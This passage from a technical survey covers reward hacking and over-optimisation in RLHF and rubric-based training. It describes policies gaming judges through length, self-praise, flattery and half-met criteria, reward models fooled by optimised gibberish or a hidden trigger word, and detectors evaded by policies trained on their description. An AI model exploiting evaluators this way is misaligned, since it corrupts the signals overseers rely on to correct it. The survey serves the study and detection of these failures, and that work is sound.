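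Human ratings are another difficulty. The protocol requires them during calibration and then every 20 checkpoints, but calculating a correlation with human ratings at checkpoint 8 requires ratings from that checkpoint. The study covered 32 combinations of task, model, training method and judge, with ten checkpoints each. If its 1,200 annotated pairs were the only human labels, each combination had on average fewer than four per checkpoint, far too few to estimate a correlation.

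The correlation can also fall without the judge becoming less accurate. Suppose the judge's score is true quality plus random noise, and human ratings measure true quality exactly. A correlation of 0.84 then means that true quality has about 1.55 times the spread of the noise. If training made the answers more alike in quality and halved that spread, the correlation would drop to 0.61, even though the judge's errors were no larger than before. In this study the human win rate also fell, so the answers probably did get worse. But a tester who sees only the correlation can't tell whether the answers got worse or just became more alike, and should also check the average human rating.

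### How well the detectors worked

Akter and colleagues report that the three detectors together had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% on summaries with GPT-4 as the judge, the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in the main results. A fuller table in the appendix gives an overall precision of 71.7% and recall of 75.2%. People had identified gaming in about 17% of cases. Among 1,000 answers, 171 of them gamed, a detector with the overall figures would flag about 129 correctly and 51 wrongly, and miss 42.

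The next table compares detectors by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of about 0.29.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Answer length only | 0.534 |
| Formatting features, such as bullet points and headings | 0.565 |
| Probe-based detection | 0.651 |
| KL regularisation | 0.652 |
| Disagreement among reward models | 0.687 |
| The other two detectors, without the stress test | 0.694 |
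| Judge with a prompt that guards against tricks | 0.700 |
| All three detectors | 0.734 |
| All three detectors with the guarded judge | 0.789 |

The paper labels the sixth row "correlation tracking", but its figures match those for the full set of detectors minus the stress test, so the stress test adds four points of F1. With only about 205 real cases of gaming in the data, recall alone has a margin of error of about six points. Comparing detectors on the same answers is somewhat more precise, but the four-point gain is still small. Changing the judge's prompt did nearly as well as the full set of detectors and is much simpler.

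The stress test is weak at detecting exploits that don't involve format. By itself, it caught 11% to 18% of cases in which the policy stated falsehoods confidently, agreed with the user or invented citations. The correlation tracker caught 67% to 71%, as expected given its access to human ratings.

The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for the stress test in games and simulated robotics. These figures belong to six other detectors, none of which edits anything, and had already appeared in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). The evidence for the stress test therefore comes only from the experiments with language models.

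### Training against a rubric

Some developers now train policies with a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for each prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. A tester can therefore see which criteria the policy gained points on, but needs an independent measure to tell whether the answers improved.

In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B with such rubrics on medical questions, then scored its answers on two sets of criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. On detailed criteria like those used in training, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On criteria that physicians had agreed on and training never used, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same AI judge, not used in training, applied both sets, so the difference must come from the criteria. Two judges that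 saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons. But no clinicians rated the answers.

The trained policy's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the reply should not bury the advice to seek care. Length was only part of the problem, since a policy trained with half the response limit wrote answers that were 42% shorter but did hardly any better on the physicians' criteria (27.1).

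The researchers had also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric reward changed.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

The rubric reward passes the rewording test but fails the corruption test, because deleting the most important advice changes the score no more than paraphrasing does. If the effects add up, an answer that dropped that advice but named one more item could gain about six points. This happens because the weighted sum lets easy criteria make up for a missed essential one. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, raised the final score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. That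 was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

In a repeat of the medical training, the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps and ended at 23.8. A tester who first checked at step 100 would have missed the period when most of the drop happened. The score doesn't fall on every kind of task, though. In a similar comparison for writing tasks, the independent score rose by 16 points.

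### When the judge is wrong and when the rubric is

A policy can gain undeserved rubric points because the judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the policy's answers to 300 test prompts.

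Their main measure covers only the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous checkpoint:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

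This rate can rise even if the policy isn't learning new exploits. A weak judge makes random mistakes, so some criteria will switch from "not met" to "met" between checkpoints even if the answers are no better. Once real progress slows, these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits and push the rate up. The other results are easier to interpret. The weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

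Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In others, the judge inferred from context a claim that the answer never made, or credited an answer that only mentioned the right topic. These mistakes are good templates for corruption tests. For example, a tester can delete one part of an answer that meets a two-part criterion and check whether the judge withdraws the credit.

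A stronger training judge does not fix gaps in the rubric. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to mistakes it should avoid. An outside judge using the same rubric can expose the training judge's mistakes but not the rubric's gaps, so at least one independent measure has to work without the rubric.

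### A monitoring schedule

The intervals and sample sizes below are suggestions based on these studies. The tester should choose about 300 prompts that the policy never trains on, and use the same ones throughout.

| When | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The evaluator's score, the score after rewording and corruption, and the independent measure, all for the untrained policy | Corruption lowers the score no more than rewording does |
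| Every 10 steps up to step 50, then every 25 | The evaluator's score, answer length, the share of near-identical answers and the share with no real answer | A sudden jump in any of them |
| At steps 25 and 50, then every 25 | The independent measure | It falls, or stays flat, at two checks in a row while the evaluator's score rises |
| At step 50, then every 50 | The score after rewording and corrupting 100 of the current policy's answers | The gain over the untrained policy shrinks after rewording, or corruption lowers the score less than it did before training |
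| After any warning, and at the end | Human readers compare 50 of the highest-scoring answers with the untrained policy's answers | Readers prefer the untrained policy |

If a task has verified answers, they should be the independent measure. For other tasks, a strong judge from another model family can compare the policy's answers with the untrained policy's, in both orders and without the rubric. A win rate from 300 prompts has a margin of error of about six points, so a two-point drop between checkpoints could easily be noise. A collapse like the one in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* would be obvious.

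*Rubric Dropout* (2026) follows a similar routine. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers to prompts unlike those in training. The paper argues that bias can't explain why the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise, because a fixed bias would shift all of a judge's scores by the same amount. This is true only if the bias stays fixed. If the stronger judge marks down long answers, its scores will fall as the answers grow longer, whether or not they get worse, so the schedule also includes human readers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for policies trained with ordinary judges, whose scores rose with the training judge and then fell with the stronger one.

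Testers need the independent measure to interpret the rewording results. If the independent measure is flat and rewording removes much of the gain, the policy has probably learned the evaluator's preferred style. If the measure is flat but the gain survives rewording, the policy is exploiting something other than style, and the tester should try other edits, such as removing padding or swapping the prompt. If the measure is rising, a drop in score after rewording is less urgent, because the policy is improving even if it is also picking up a style.

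For rubric rewards, the tester can regrade a sample of answers with stricter instructions. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), policies earned high scores with answers that merely claimed to be correct. Under the stricter instructions, the judge gives no credit for such claims and must quote the passage that satisfies each content criterion. If regrading lowers the trained policy's score much more than the untrained policy's, the trained policy's gain came partly from unsupported claims.

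When a panel of strong judges is too expensive to run at every check, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a signal that needs no judge. They add the rubric to the policy's own instructions, draw ten answers per prompt, and calculate how probable each answer is with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log P(answer without rubric) − log P(answer with rubric)], per token

If the average token has a probability of 0.40 with the rubric and 0.32 without it, the gap is log(0.32 / 0.40), or −0.22. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's reward gave no sign that training should stop. However, each run used only one random seed. The gap also measures only how far the policy has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be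 used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

After a confirmed warning, the safest response is to return to the checkpoint with the best independent score and repair the evaluator before continuing training. Akter and colleagues instead kept training and intervened when their detectors gave a warning, for example by cutting the scores of flagged answers by 20%. The final policy won 60.4% of human comparisons, against 52.1% without intervention and 54.2% with the same extra computing but no detectors. But a detector that affects the reward becomes part of what the policy optimises. The detectors' precision fell from 74.2% to 65.9% when the researchers trained policies with a description of the stress test and instructions to evade it.

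Choosing a checkpoint by its score on an independent measure also makes that measure less independent. If a tester picks the highest-scoring of 12 checkpoints, part of that checkpoint's lead will be luck. The tester should therefore set aside a second group of prompts, and preferably some human ratings, and use them only once, on the chosen checkpoint.

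## Whether test results predict over-optimisation

Rewording and corruption tests don't directly measure how easily a policy can exploit a reward model, though a model that passes them ought to be harder to exploit. Passing on ordinary texts doesn't guarantee that the model will score an optimised policy's responses correctly, and neither does high accuracy on held-out pairs. In *Reward Under Attack*, a process reward model's scores were stable under rewording and changed sharply in response to invented assumptions, but the policy trained against it still collapsed.

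One such case doesn't rule out a link on average. Researchers can look for a link by comparing many reward models, or by making one reward model more robust and checking whether policies optimised against it improve.

### Measuring the degree of over-optimisation

Kim and colleagues compared 14 public reward models on mathematics, where correct answers provide an independent measure. A policy wrote 1,024 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked its favourite from samples of up to 1,024, which corresponds to about 5.9 nats. The researchers fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve once to the reward model's own scores and once to true quality. They then defined the degree of over-optimisation:

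γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-quality curve

Suppose true quality follows d(1 − 0.25d) and the reward model's score follows d(1.2 − 0.1d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Up to d = 2.44, the area between the curves is 1.32 and the area under the quality curve is 1.76, so γ is about 0.75. Quality peaks at d = 2.

However, γ would also be 0.75 if quality rose as 0.6d and the score as 1.05d, even though quality would never fall. So γ measures how far the score departs from quality, but not whether or where quality starts to fall. The two curves also have to share a scale, or a reward model could get a high γ just because its scores are large.

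Reward models with a lower γ tended to produce better policies. For policies trained by PPO, the r² (the share of the variation between reward models that a straight-line fit explains) was above 0.7. Kim and colleagues also report a close fit between γ and best-of-64 accuracy. On the same 500 problems, the two are partly related by construction, because best-of-64 accuracy is one point on the curve that determines γ. The PPO results and those on a separate set of Chinese exam problems are better evidence.

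Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model. Kim and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper benchmark that would predict it.

### Which benchmarks predict it

They tried 16 designs, which all use the same 500 problems to check whether a reward model scores correct solutions above wrong ones. The table shows how well seven of the designs predicted γ, with correct answers as the measure of quality.

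| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r², MetaMATH-Mistral policy | r², Llama 3 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | One from GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
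| Human solution rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| One from GPT-4o, in three styles | One from GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first design, the mathematics part of RewardBench, predicted almost nothing about over-optimisation. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones averaged 407, so a reward model could tell them apart without checking the mathematics. The answer format also revealed which solution was better.

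The rows with three styles matter most for rewording tests. Their solutions come in concise, detailed, and detailed Markdown versions, as in RM-Bench. Replacing three versions of one wrong solution with three wrong solutions from different models raised r² from 0.21 to 0.92. Kim and colleagues attribute this to diversity, since the wrong solutions from different models were almost five times as far apart in meaning as the restyled ones. Three versions of one solution also contain the same mistake, so a reward model that recognises that mistake will probably get all three comparisons right.

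Kim and colleagues' results show that restyling a few responses is a poor substitute for collecting more of them. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore start with many different responses before adding several rewordings of each. The results don't show that rewording tests fail to predict over-optimisation, because the designs measure how often a correct solution beats a wrong one, and Kim and colleagues did not compare γ with score shifts or flip rates.

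The r² values are uncertain because they are based on only 14 reward models. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.03 to 0.76 for an r² of 0.41, and about 0.83 to 0.98 for an r² of 0.94. The best design is therefore clearly better than the restyled one, but many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### A benchmark can fit one measure too closely

Kim and colleagues warn against choosing a benchmark only because it predicts γ. One design predicted γ with an r² of nearly 0.9 but PPO results with an r² of 0.74, while the best designs for predicting PPO results exceeded 0.83. They see this as a case of Goodhart's law.

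Their explanation depends on how the benchmark counts success. Suppose a reward model scores a correct solution above eight of nine wrong ones. A strict rule counts this as a failure because one wrong solution beat the correct one, while a rule that averages over pairs gives it 8/9. The strict rule suits best-of-n, which uses only the top-ranked solution. PPO learns from the scores of all the solutions it samples, so partial success also counts.

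The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for the decline is weak. Kim and colleagues could run PPO with only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other. With ten models, an r² of 0.74 has a confidence interval from about 0.25 to 0.93, which includes 0.83.

They also tested their approach on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16. It predicted the code results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. For safety, its r² was not significant, although the rank correlation was above 0.6. RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation for safety, so the reward models that scored highest on it tended to select less safe answers.

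Elsewhere, benchmark scores have often been weak predictors. Among eight strong reward models in *RewardBench 2*, the one with the lowest RM-Bench score produced the best policy after PPO, though the policies differed too little for there to be much to predict. The best of three benchmarks in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Those values are consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, and with so few models, a correlation below about 0.89 could plausibly be chance.

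*R-Align* (2026) gives more support to the idea behind corruption tests. It studies generative reward models, which can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Their accuracy on one benchmark correlated only 0.37 with the performance of the policies they trained, but a score that took their reasoning into account correlated 0.95. The comparison somewhat favours the second score, because all the models were between 73% and 76% accurate, a range too narrow to separate them well.

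### Training a reward model to ignore paraphrases

Correlations can't show that robustness causes the better results, since a stronger model may be both more robust and more accurate. The developers of *reWordBench* therefore trained reward models that differed only in how they treated paraphrases. Their training data gave each response y a human score s, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a paraphrase y′ of each response. The loss for one example was:

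loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

The first term rewards agreement with the human score, and the second penalises any difference between the scores for the original and the paraphrase. They set α to 10. If the human score is 4 and the model gives the original 3.5 and the paraphrase 3.0, the loss is 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75, of which 2.5 comes from the half-point difference between the two wordings.

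As a control, they trained another model on the same paraphrases but treated them as ordinary extra examples with the same human score. The table shows results on Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench where the two responses differ subtly.

| Reward model | Accuracy on original items | Accuracy after the changes | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 16.6 |
| Paraphrases as extra examples | 67.5% | 54.6% | 12.9 |
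| Penalty on score differences | 66.4% | 57.7% | 8.7 |

The penalty roughly halved the drop but lowered accuracy on the original items by 4.2 points. It may have made the model less sensitive to content as well as to wording, and a corruption test would help show whether it did.

Nearly all the improvement on these items came from changes the model had not trained on, such as added quotation marks. The drop after paraphrasing alone hardly changed (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), possibly because some paraphrases were faulty. If a paraphrase loses the subtle detail that made one response better, training should not make the model keep its old preference. On ordinary chat items, where paraphrasing is less likely to lose such a detail, the drop after paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points.

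The developers then used each reward model to choose the best of 64 responses. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the policy on responses chosen this way and drew one response from it per prompt. Llama-3-70B-Instruct judged the responses, and those obtained using the penalised model beat those obtained using the standard model up to 59% of the time. Controlling more strictly for length didn't change the overall result.

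The same Llama model wrote the training paraphrases and judged the outputs. The penalty trains the reward model to score Llama's paraphrases as highly as the originals, and a Llama judge may favour responses phrased that way. A judge from another model family, or human readers, would remove this doubt.

### Why one level of optimisation is not enough

Even a fair win at best-of-64 wouldn't show that the penalised model resists over-optimisation. It could simply be better at picking good responses early on. Here are invented gold scores for two reward models, using Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve:

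| Responses per prompt | Model A (α = 1, β = 0.25) | Model B (α = 1.2, β = 0.34) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 64 | 0.99 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

Model B gives better results when it selects the best of 64 responses, but quality peaks sooner and falls faster when a policy optimises against it. A researcher who tested only best-of-64 would call B the more robust model. Fine-tuning on the best of 64 has the same limitation, because the policy learns to imitate responses from a single level of selection. To tell the models apart, the researcher has to continue optimising until response quality clearly falls for at least one of them.

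### What other repairs did for optimised policies

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained reward models on examples similar to both kinds of edit test. A language model listed the qualities that mattered for a question, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrote answers to make one quality better or worse, and the reward model learned to prefer the better version. To discourage reliance on style, the researchers also matched pairs of answers with an unrelated question and trained the reward model to score them equally, since neither answered it.

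On their reconstruction of reWordBench, one of these models was more accurate than the comparison models on 21 of 23 kinds of change, none of which it had trained on. Part of that lead already existed on the original items. The model's accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to its accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 21.5% for a model trained with an earlier method, RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared best-of-n results at several values of n, with GPT-4 as the judge. The last column is calculated from their figures and leaves out ties.

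| Responses per prompt | New model wins | Standard model wins | Ties | New model's share of wins without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 67% |
| 8 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 67% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 66% |
| 32 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 67% |

Both models' win rates rise with n because there are fewer ties. The two models probably pick the same response more often when they have fewer to choose from. Excluding ties, the new model wins two-thirds of the time at every n. If optimisation were increasingly damaging the standard model's choices, that share should grow. The results suggest that the new model chooses better throughout, which is valuable but different from delaying over-optimisation. Best-of-32 reaches only 2.5 nats, so over-optimisation may not have begun.

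Two further tests used more specific measures. On grade-school mathematics problems, the new model kept a steady lead in correct answers as n grew. On harmful requests, its advantage over the other models widened with n, while refusals of harmless requests stayed about the same. This safety result is the study's best sign that robustness slows over-optimisation, but it covers only one kind of failure, and Srivastava and colleagues didn't train a policy by reinforcement learning.

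Pathmanathan and Huang searched for bad responses that their reward model scored highly and good ones that it scored poorly, then added them to its training data with the correct labels. Averaged over four kinds of corruption in the test responses (padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings), the retrained model was more robust, though it was slightly less robust to capital letters. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs of responses fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so either fall could be due to chance.

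According to a Gemini judge, using the repaired reward model led to slightly less harmful responses under best-of-16 and a less harmful policy after PPO. But the researchers stopped PPO early, which is a common way to avoid over-optimisation. They show that the repair did no harm at moderate levels of optimisation, but not how the two policies would have compared if training had continued. They don't claim that their reward model is robust to every change of style or wording.

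*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) comes closer to answering the question because it follows quality throughout training. Its method also expands the reward model's training data with responses that fool the model. In a realistic training run, policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with a standard one. In experiments with a gold reward model, the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. The main benefit was therefore that quality declined later, which comparing only the best checkpoints would largely have missed.

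Comparing policies after the same number of training steps can mislead, though, because a policy may learn more slowly from a repaired reward model. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies moved least from their starting point when the reward model had the strongest adversarial training. A policy that has moved less has also had less opportunity to exploit its reward model. An AI judge preferred policies trained with the adversarially trained reward models, but there was no significant difference between medium and strong adversarial training. To separate better scoring from slower learning, researchers should also compare policies at the same KL divergence from the starting point.

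### When the test becomes training data

Each of these repairs makes some edit tests less informative. As with the summary metrics, the tester then needs new kinds of edits, not just new texts.

*HARVE* illustrates the difference. Its method repairs a reward model without retraining it. An ordinary reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The repair changes only these weights, in four steps:

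1. Choose the three or four kinds of flaw that the reward model handles worst, and find pairs in which it prefers the flawed answer.
2. For each kind, average the difference between the flawed answer's numbers and the good answer's. This gives a direction that the model wrongly rewards.
3. Find the part of the weights that points along these directions.
4. Subtract that part, multiplied by a strength α.

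Suppose a reward model has only two weights, 3 and 4, and wrongly rewards the feature that the first weight applies to. With a correction strength of α = 1, the weights become 0 and 4, so the model ignores that feature. With α = 1.25, they become −0.75 and 4, so the model penalises it. The researchers chose an α above 1 for all eight reward models. This could create a new flaw, because a policy might then gain reward by avoiding features that good answers sometimes need.

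The table shows the share of pairs in which the reward models preferred the good answer, before and after the repair. It lists three of the eight models and the average change across all eight.

| Reward model | Flaws used in the repair | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 (0.6B) | 53% → 86% | 73% → 78% |
| RM-Mistral (7B) | 68% → 90% | 72% → 77% |
| InternLM2-reward (20B) | 73% → 88% | 83% → 81% |
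| Average change, all eight | +24 points | +1 point |

A tester who looked only at the flaws used in the repair would greatly overestimate the improvement on the others. The models had less room to improve on the other flaws, but the difference is too small to explain the gap. The paper's text says that all eight models improved on these other flaws, but its results table shows that three got slightly worse. The average also combines different effects, as the models gained about 6 points on answers to the wrong prompt and lost about 1 point on polished but wrong answers.

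Scores on RM-Bench rose for seven of the eight models, but this is weaker evidence of wider benefits because the researchers also considered RM-Bench results when choosing the repair strength for each model. *HARVE* has no results for optimised policies, and its developers list this as a limitation.

The paraphrase penalty transferred much better, since on Chat Hard it helped more with unfamiliar changes than with paraphrases. A developer can't assume either outcome. One precaution is to sort the changes into families, such as wording, layout, irrelevant additions and missing content, and to keep at least one family out of training and tuning. Holding out synonyms while training on paraphrases would make the test too easy, because the two are nearly the same change. The tester should report results for familiar and unfamiliar families separately, and replace a held-out family once developers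 have used it to choose between reward models.

### An experiment that would answer the question

Zang and colleagues linked their audit to training with ten reward models, but they chose models from the two extremes and compared finished policies. A better experiment would train against many evaluators and track quality until it falls.

About 30 evaluators would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. The evaluators should differ in robustness but have similar accuracy. Researchers could train five reward models from each of six base models, for example one standard, two with different paraphrase penalties, one with corrupted answers added, and one with both a paraphrase penalty and corrupted answers. Comparing only reward models trained from the same base model would keep differences in general ability from being mistaken for effects of robustness.

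Before any optimisation, the researchers would fix the tests and publish each evaluator's results. These should include accuracy on ordinary pairs, the size of the rewording shift (measured in spreads) and the joint measure J. The tests should include some kinds of change that are absent from all the training data. The researchers would also write down their prediction, for example that evaluators with a higher J will reach their peak quality at a larger KL divergence.

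For best-of-n, every evaluator could score the same 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts, since the policy doesn't change. Thirty evaluators would need about 15 million scores but only 512,000 responses. Reinforcement learning takes more compute because each evaluator needs its own training runs, which would mean 90 runs with three random seeds per evaluator. The runs should continue well past the peak, without early stopping, and save checkpoints at similar KL divergences.

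The independent measure can share the proxy's biases. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) follows the gold-model design and uses Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 as the gold model for its smaller policies. On reWordBench, paraphrasing misled this model, among others. Proxies trained on its labels would probably learn some of its preferences for certain wording, and the gold model would then score a policy's use of that wording as real improvement. Verified answers would avoid this problem for mathematics and code. For open-ended chat, human readers could compare a sample of responses from each stage without knowing which evaluator or checkpoint produced them.

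For every evaluator, the researchers would report the highest quality reached, the KL divergence at which it occurred and the quality lost by a fixed later point. They would then check whether the edit tests predict these results better than accuracy alone. If quality usually declines later with the higher-J evaluator when two are equally accurate, developers have a reason to use J when choosing between them. If J doesn't improve predictions after accounting for accuracy, developers can still use the tests to find faults, but shouldn't use them to choose which evaluator to train on.

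## Over-optimisation the tests miss, and checks that can catch it

An evaluator's flaws can escape rewording and corruption tests in four main ways, which need different checks.

### Flaws in the meaning of an answer

Rewording an answer preserves its meaning, including any flaws in that meaning. Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan that is bound to lose money, and the policy replies that the plan is excellent. If the evaluator gives the same high score to a paraphrase that calls the plan superb, it passes the rewording test while rewarding flattery. The test also misses evaluators that reward confident errors or empty, cautious replies, for the same reason.

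Self-praise in answers is another example. In one experiment from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, researchers added a sentence of praise to the worse response and a warning to the better one, trying up to five such pairs of sentences. On harmlessness pairs, this reversed 36% of the larger Skywork model's correct preferences and 33% of the smaller model's. A rewording test would leave this exploit in place, because the reworded praise would still describe the answer as helpful and safe.

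A tester can build a corruption test for a particular flaw, but only if they already suspect it. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces a benchmark that pairs correct answers with wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini edited to be longer, more structured or more positive in tone. An evaluator may prefer an edited wrong answer for reasons unrelated to the edit, so the tester should also score the original wrong answer. If the original loses to the correct answer but the edited version wins, the edit made the difference.

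### Errors that remain after selection

A policy's own errors can be harder to detect than planted ones because optimisation removes those that are easy to detect. Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain an error. The evaluator detects 180 of these and gives them low scores, so its detection rate in a corruption test with similar errors would be 90%. The other 820 answers get high scores, and 20 of them contain an error that the evaluator missed, while 800 are correct.

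Selection has cut the error rate from 20% to 2.4%, but the evaluator detects none of the remaining errors. If those errors also raise the score, for example because a bold wrong claim scores better than a careful correct one, further training will make them more common. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, weak judges gave credit for half-met criteria, which are errors of this kind.

Someone has to check the policy's high-scoring answers for errors. Editing the policy's current answers can't replace this check, because the tester would be adding new errors instead of finding the ones already there.

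### Text that no tester would write

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for meaningless text that reward models score highly. They tested two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one built on Llama 3.1 and one on Qwen3. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2. The table compares two sets of optimised nonsense with random nonsense and with GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

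| Text | Llama-based model: average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random nonsense | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Optimised nonsense, first set | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Optimised nonsense, second set | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

Testing random nonsense would have revealed no problem with either model. Scoring excerpts could have been just as misleading, because in the first set for the Llama-based model, average scores stayed below GPT-5's until almost the whole text was present. Rewording and corruption tests don't cover such texts, because a rewording needs a meaning to preserve and a corruption test starts from a sensible answer.

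The result shows that such texts exist, but not that ordinary training would find them. Zhang and colleagues used no KL penalty, and a penalty would greatly reduce the reward for this kind of text. Suppose a policy always wrote the same 2,000 tokens of nonsense, and the starting policy gave each of them a probability of 1 in 20. The policy's KL divergence from the starting policy would be 2,000 × log 20, or about 6,000 nats. With a penalty of 0.01 per nat, it would lose about 60 points of reward, more than twice the 26 points by which the best nonsense beat GPT-5's answers.

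A weak penalty might not be enough, and a policy can also collapse into text that is fluent but just as unexpected, like the hotel passage that BLEURT rewarded. It takes little effort to record how probable the policy's answers are under the starting policy and to read a few of them at each checkpoint, and the reader doesn't have to be an expert to recognise nonsense.

### Flaws behind a rare pattern

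An evaluator may work well except when a text contains a particular word, phrase or layout. The poisoned reward model in *Preference Instability in Reward Models* is an extreme case, because a test set without the trigger word could not have revealed the fault.

Judges can have such flaws without any sabotage. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases to study how policies find them. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and medical tasks, and added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen pattern. The patterns were particular words, a particular layout, blessings, and self-praise. They measured quality by the score without the bonus.

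The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs. It never discovered the blessings on instruction-following tasks or the layout on medical ones, and the researchers suggest that both patterns were too rare there. In the other runs, the time of discovery depended on how often the pattern appeared in good answers early in training. They measured this with an odds ratio:

odds ratio = odds of the pattern in successful answers / odds of the pattern in unsuccessful answers

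If 20% of successful answers and 30% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds are 0.25 and 0.43, and the ratio is 0.58.

| Task | Rewarded pattern | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
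| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each task, the policy exploited patterns with a higher ratio sooner. With two tasks and three patterns in each, this order would occur by chance once in 36 times, so the evidence is suggestive at best, though the relationship also held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus. Training plausibly reinforces whatever appears in good answers, and so produces more examples of the rewarded pattern.

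A developer who stopped at step 400 would have seen no sign of the self-praise flaw on either task, though the judge had it from the start. A training run that reveals no flaw therefore doesn't show that an evaluator is reliable for a longer run, or for another policy that writes the rare pattern more often.

### Labelling a sample of high-scoring answers

The most direct check is to find out whether the answers the evaluator scores highest are good. If no program can verify them, people have to read them, so the tester needs to know how many answers they must read.

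To estimate the share of answers that fail, within a margin m and with 95% confidence, the sample size is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

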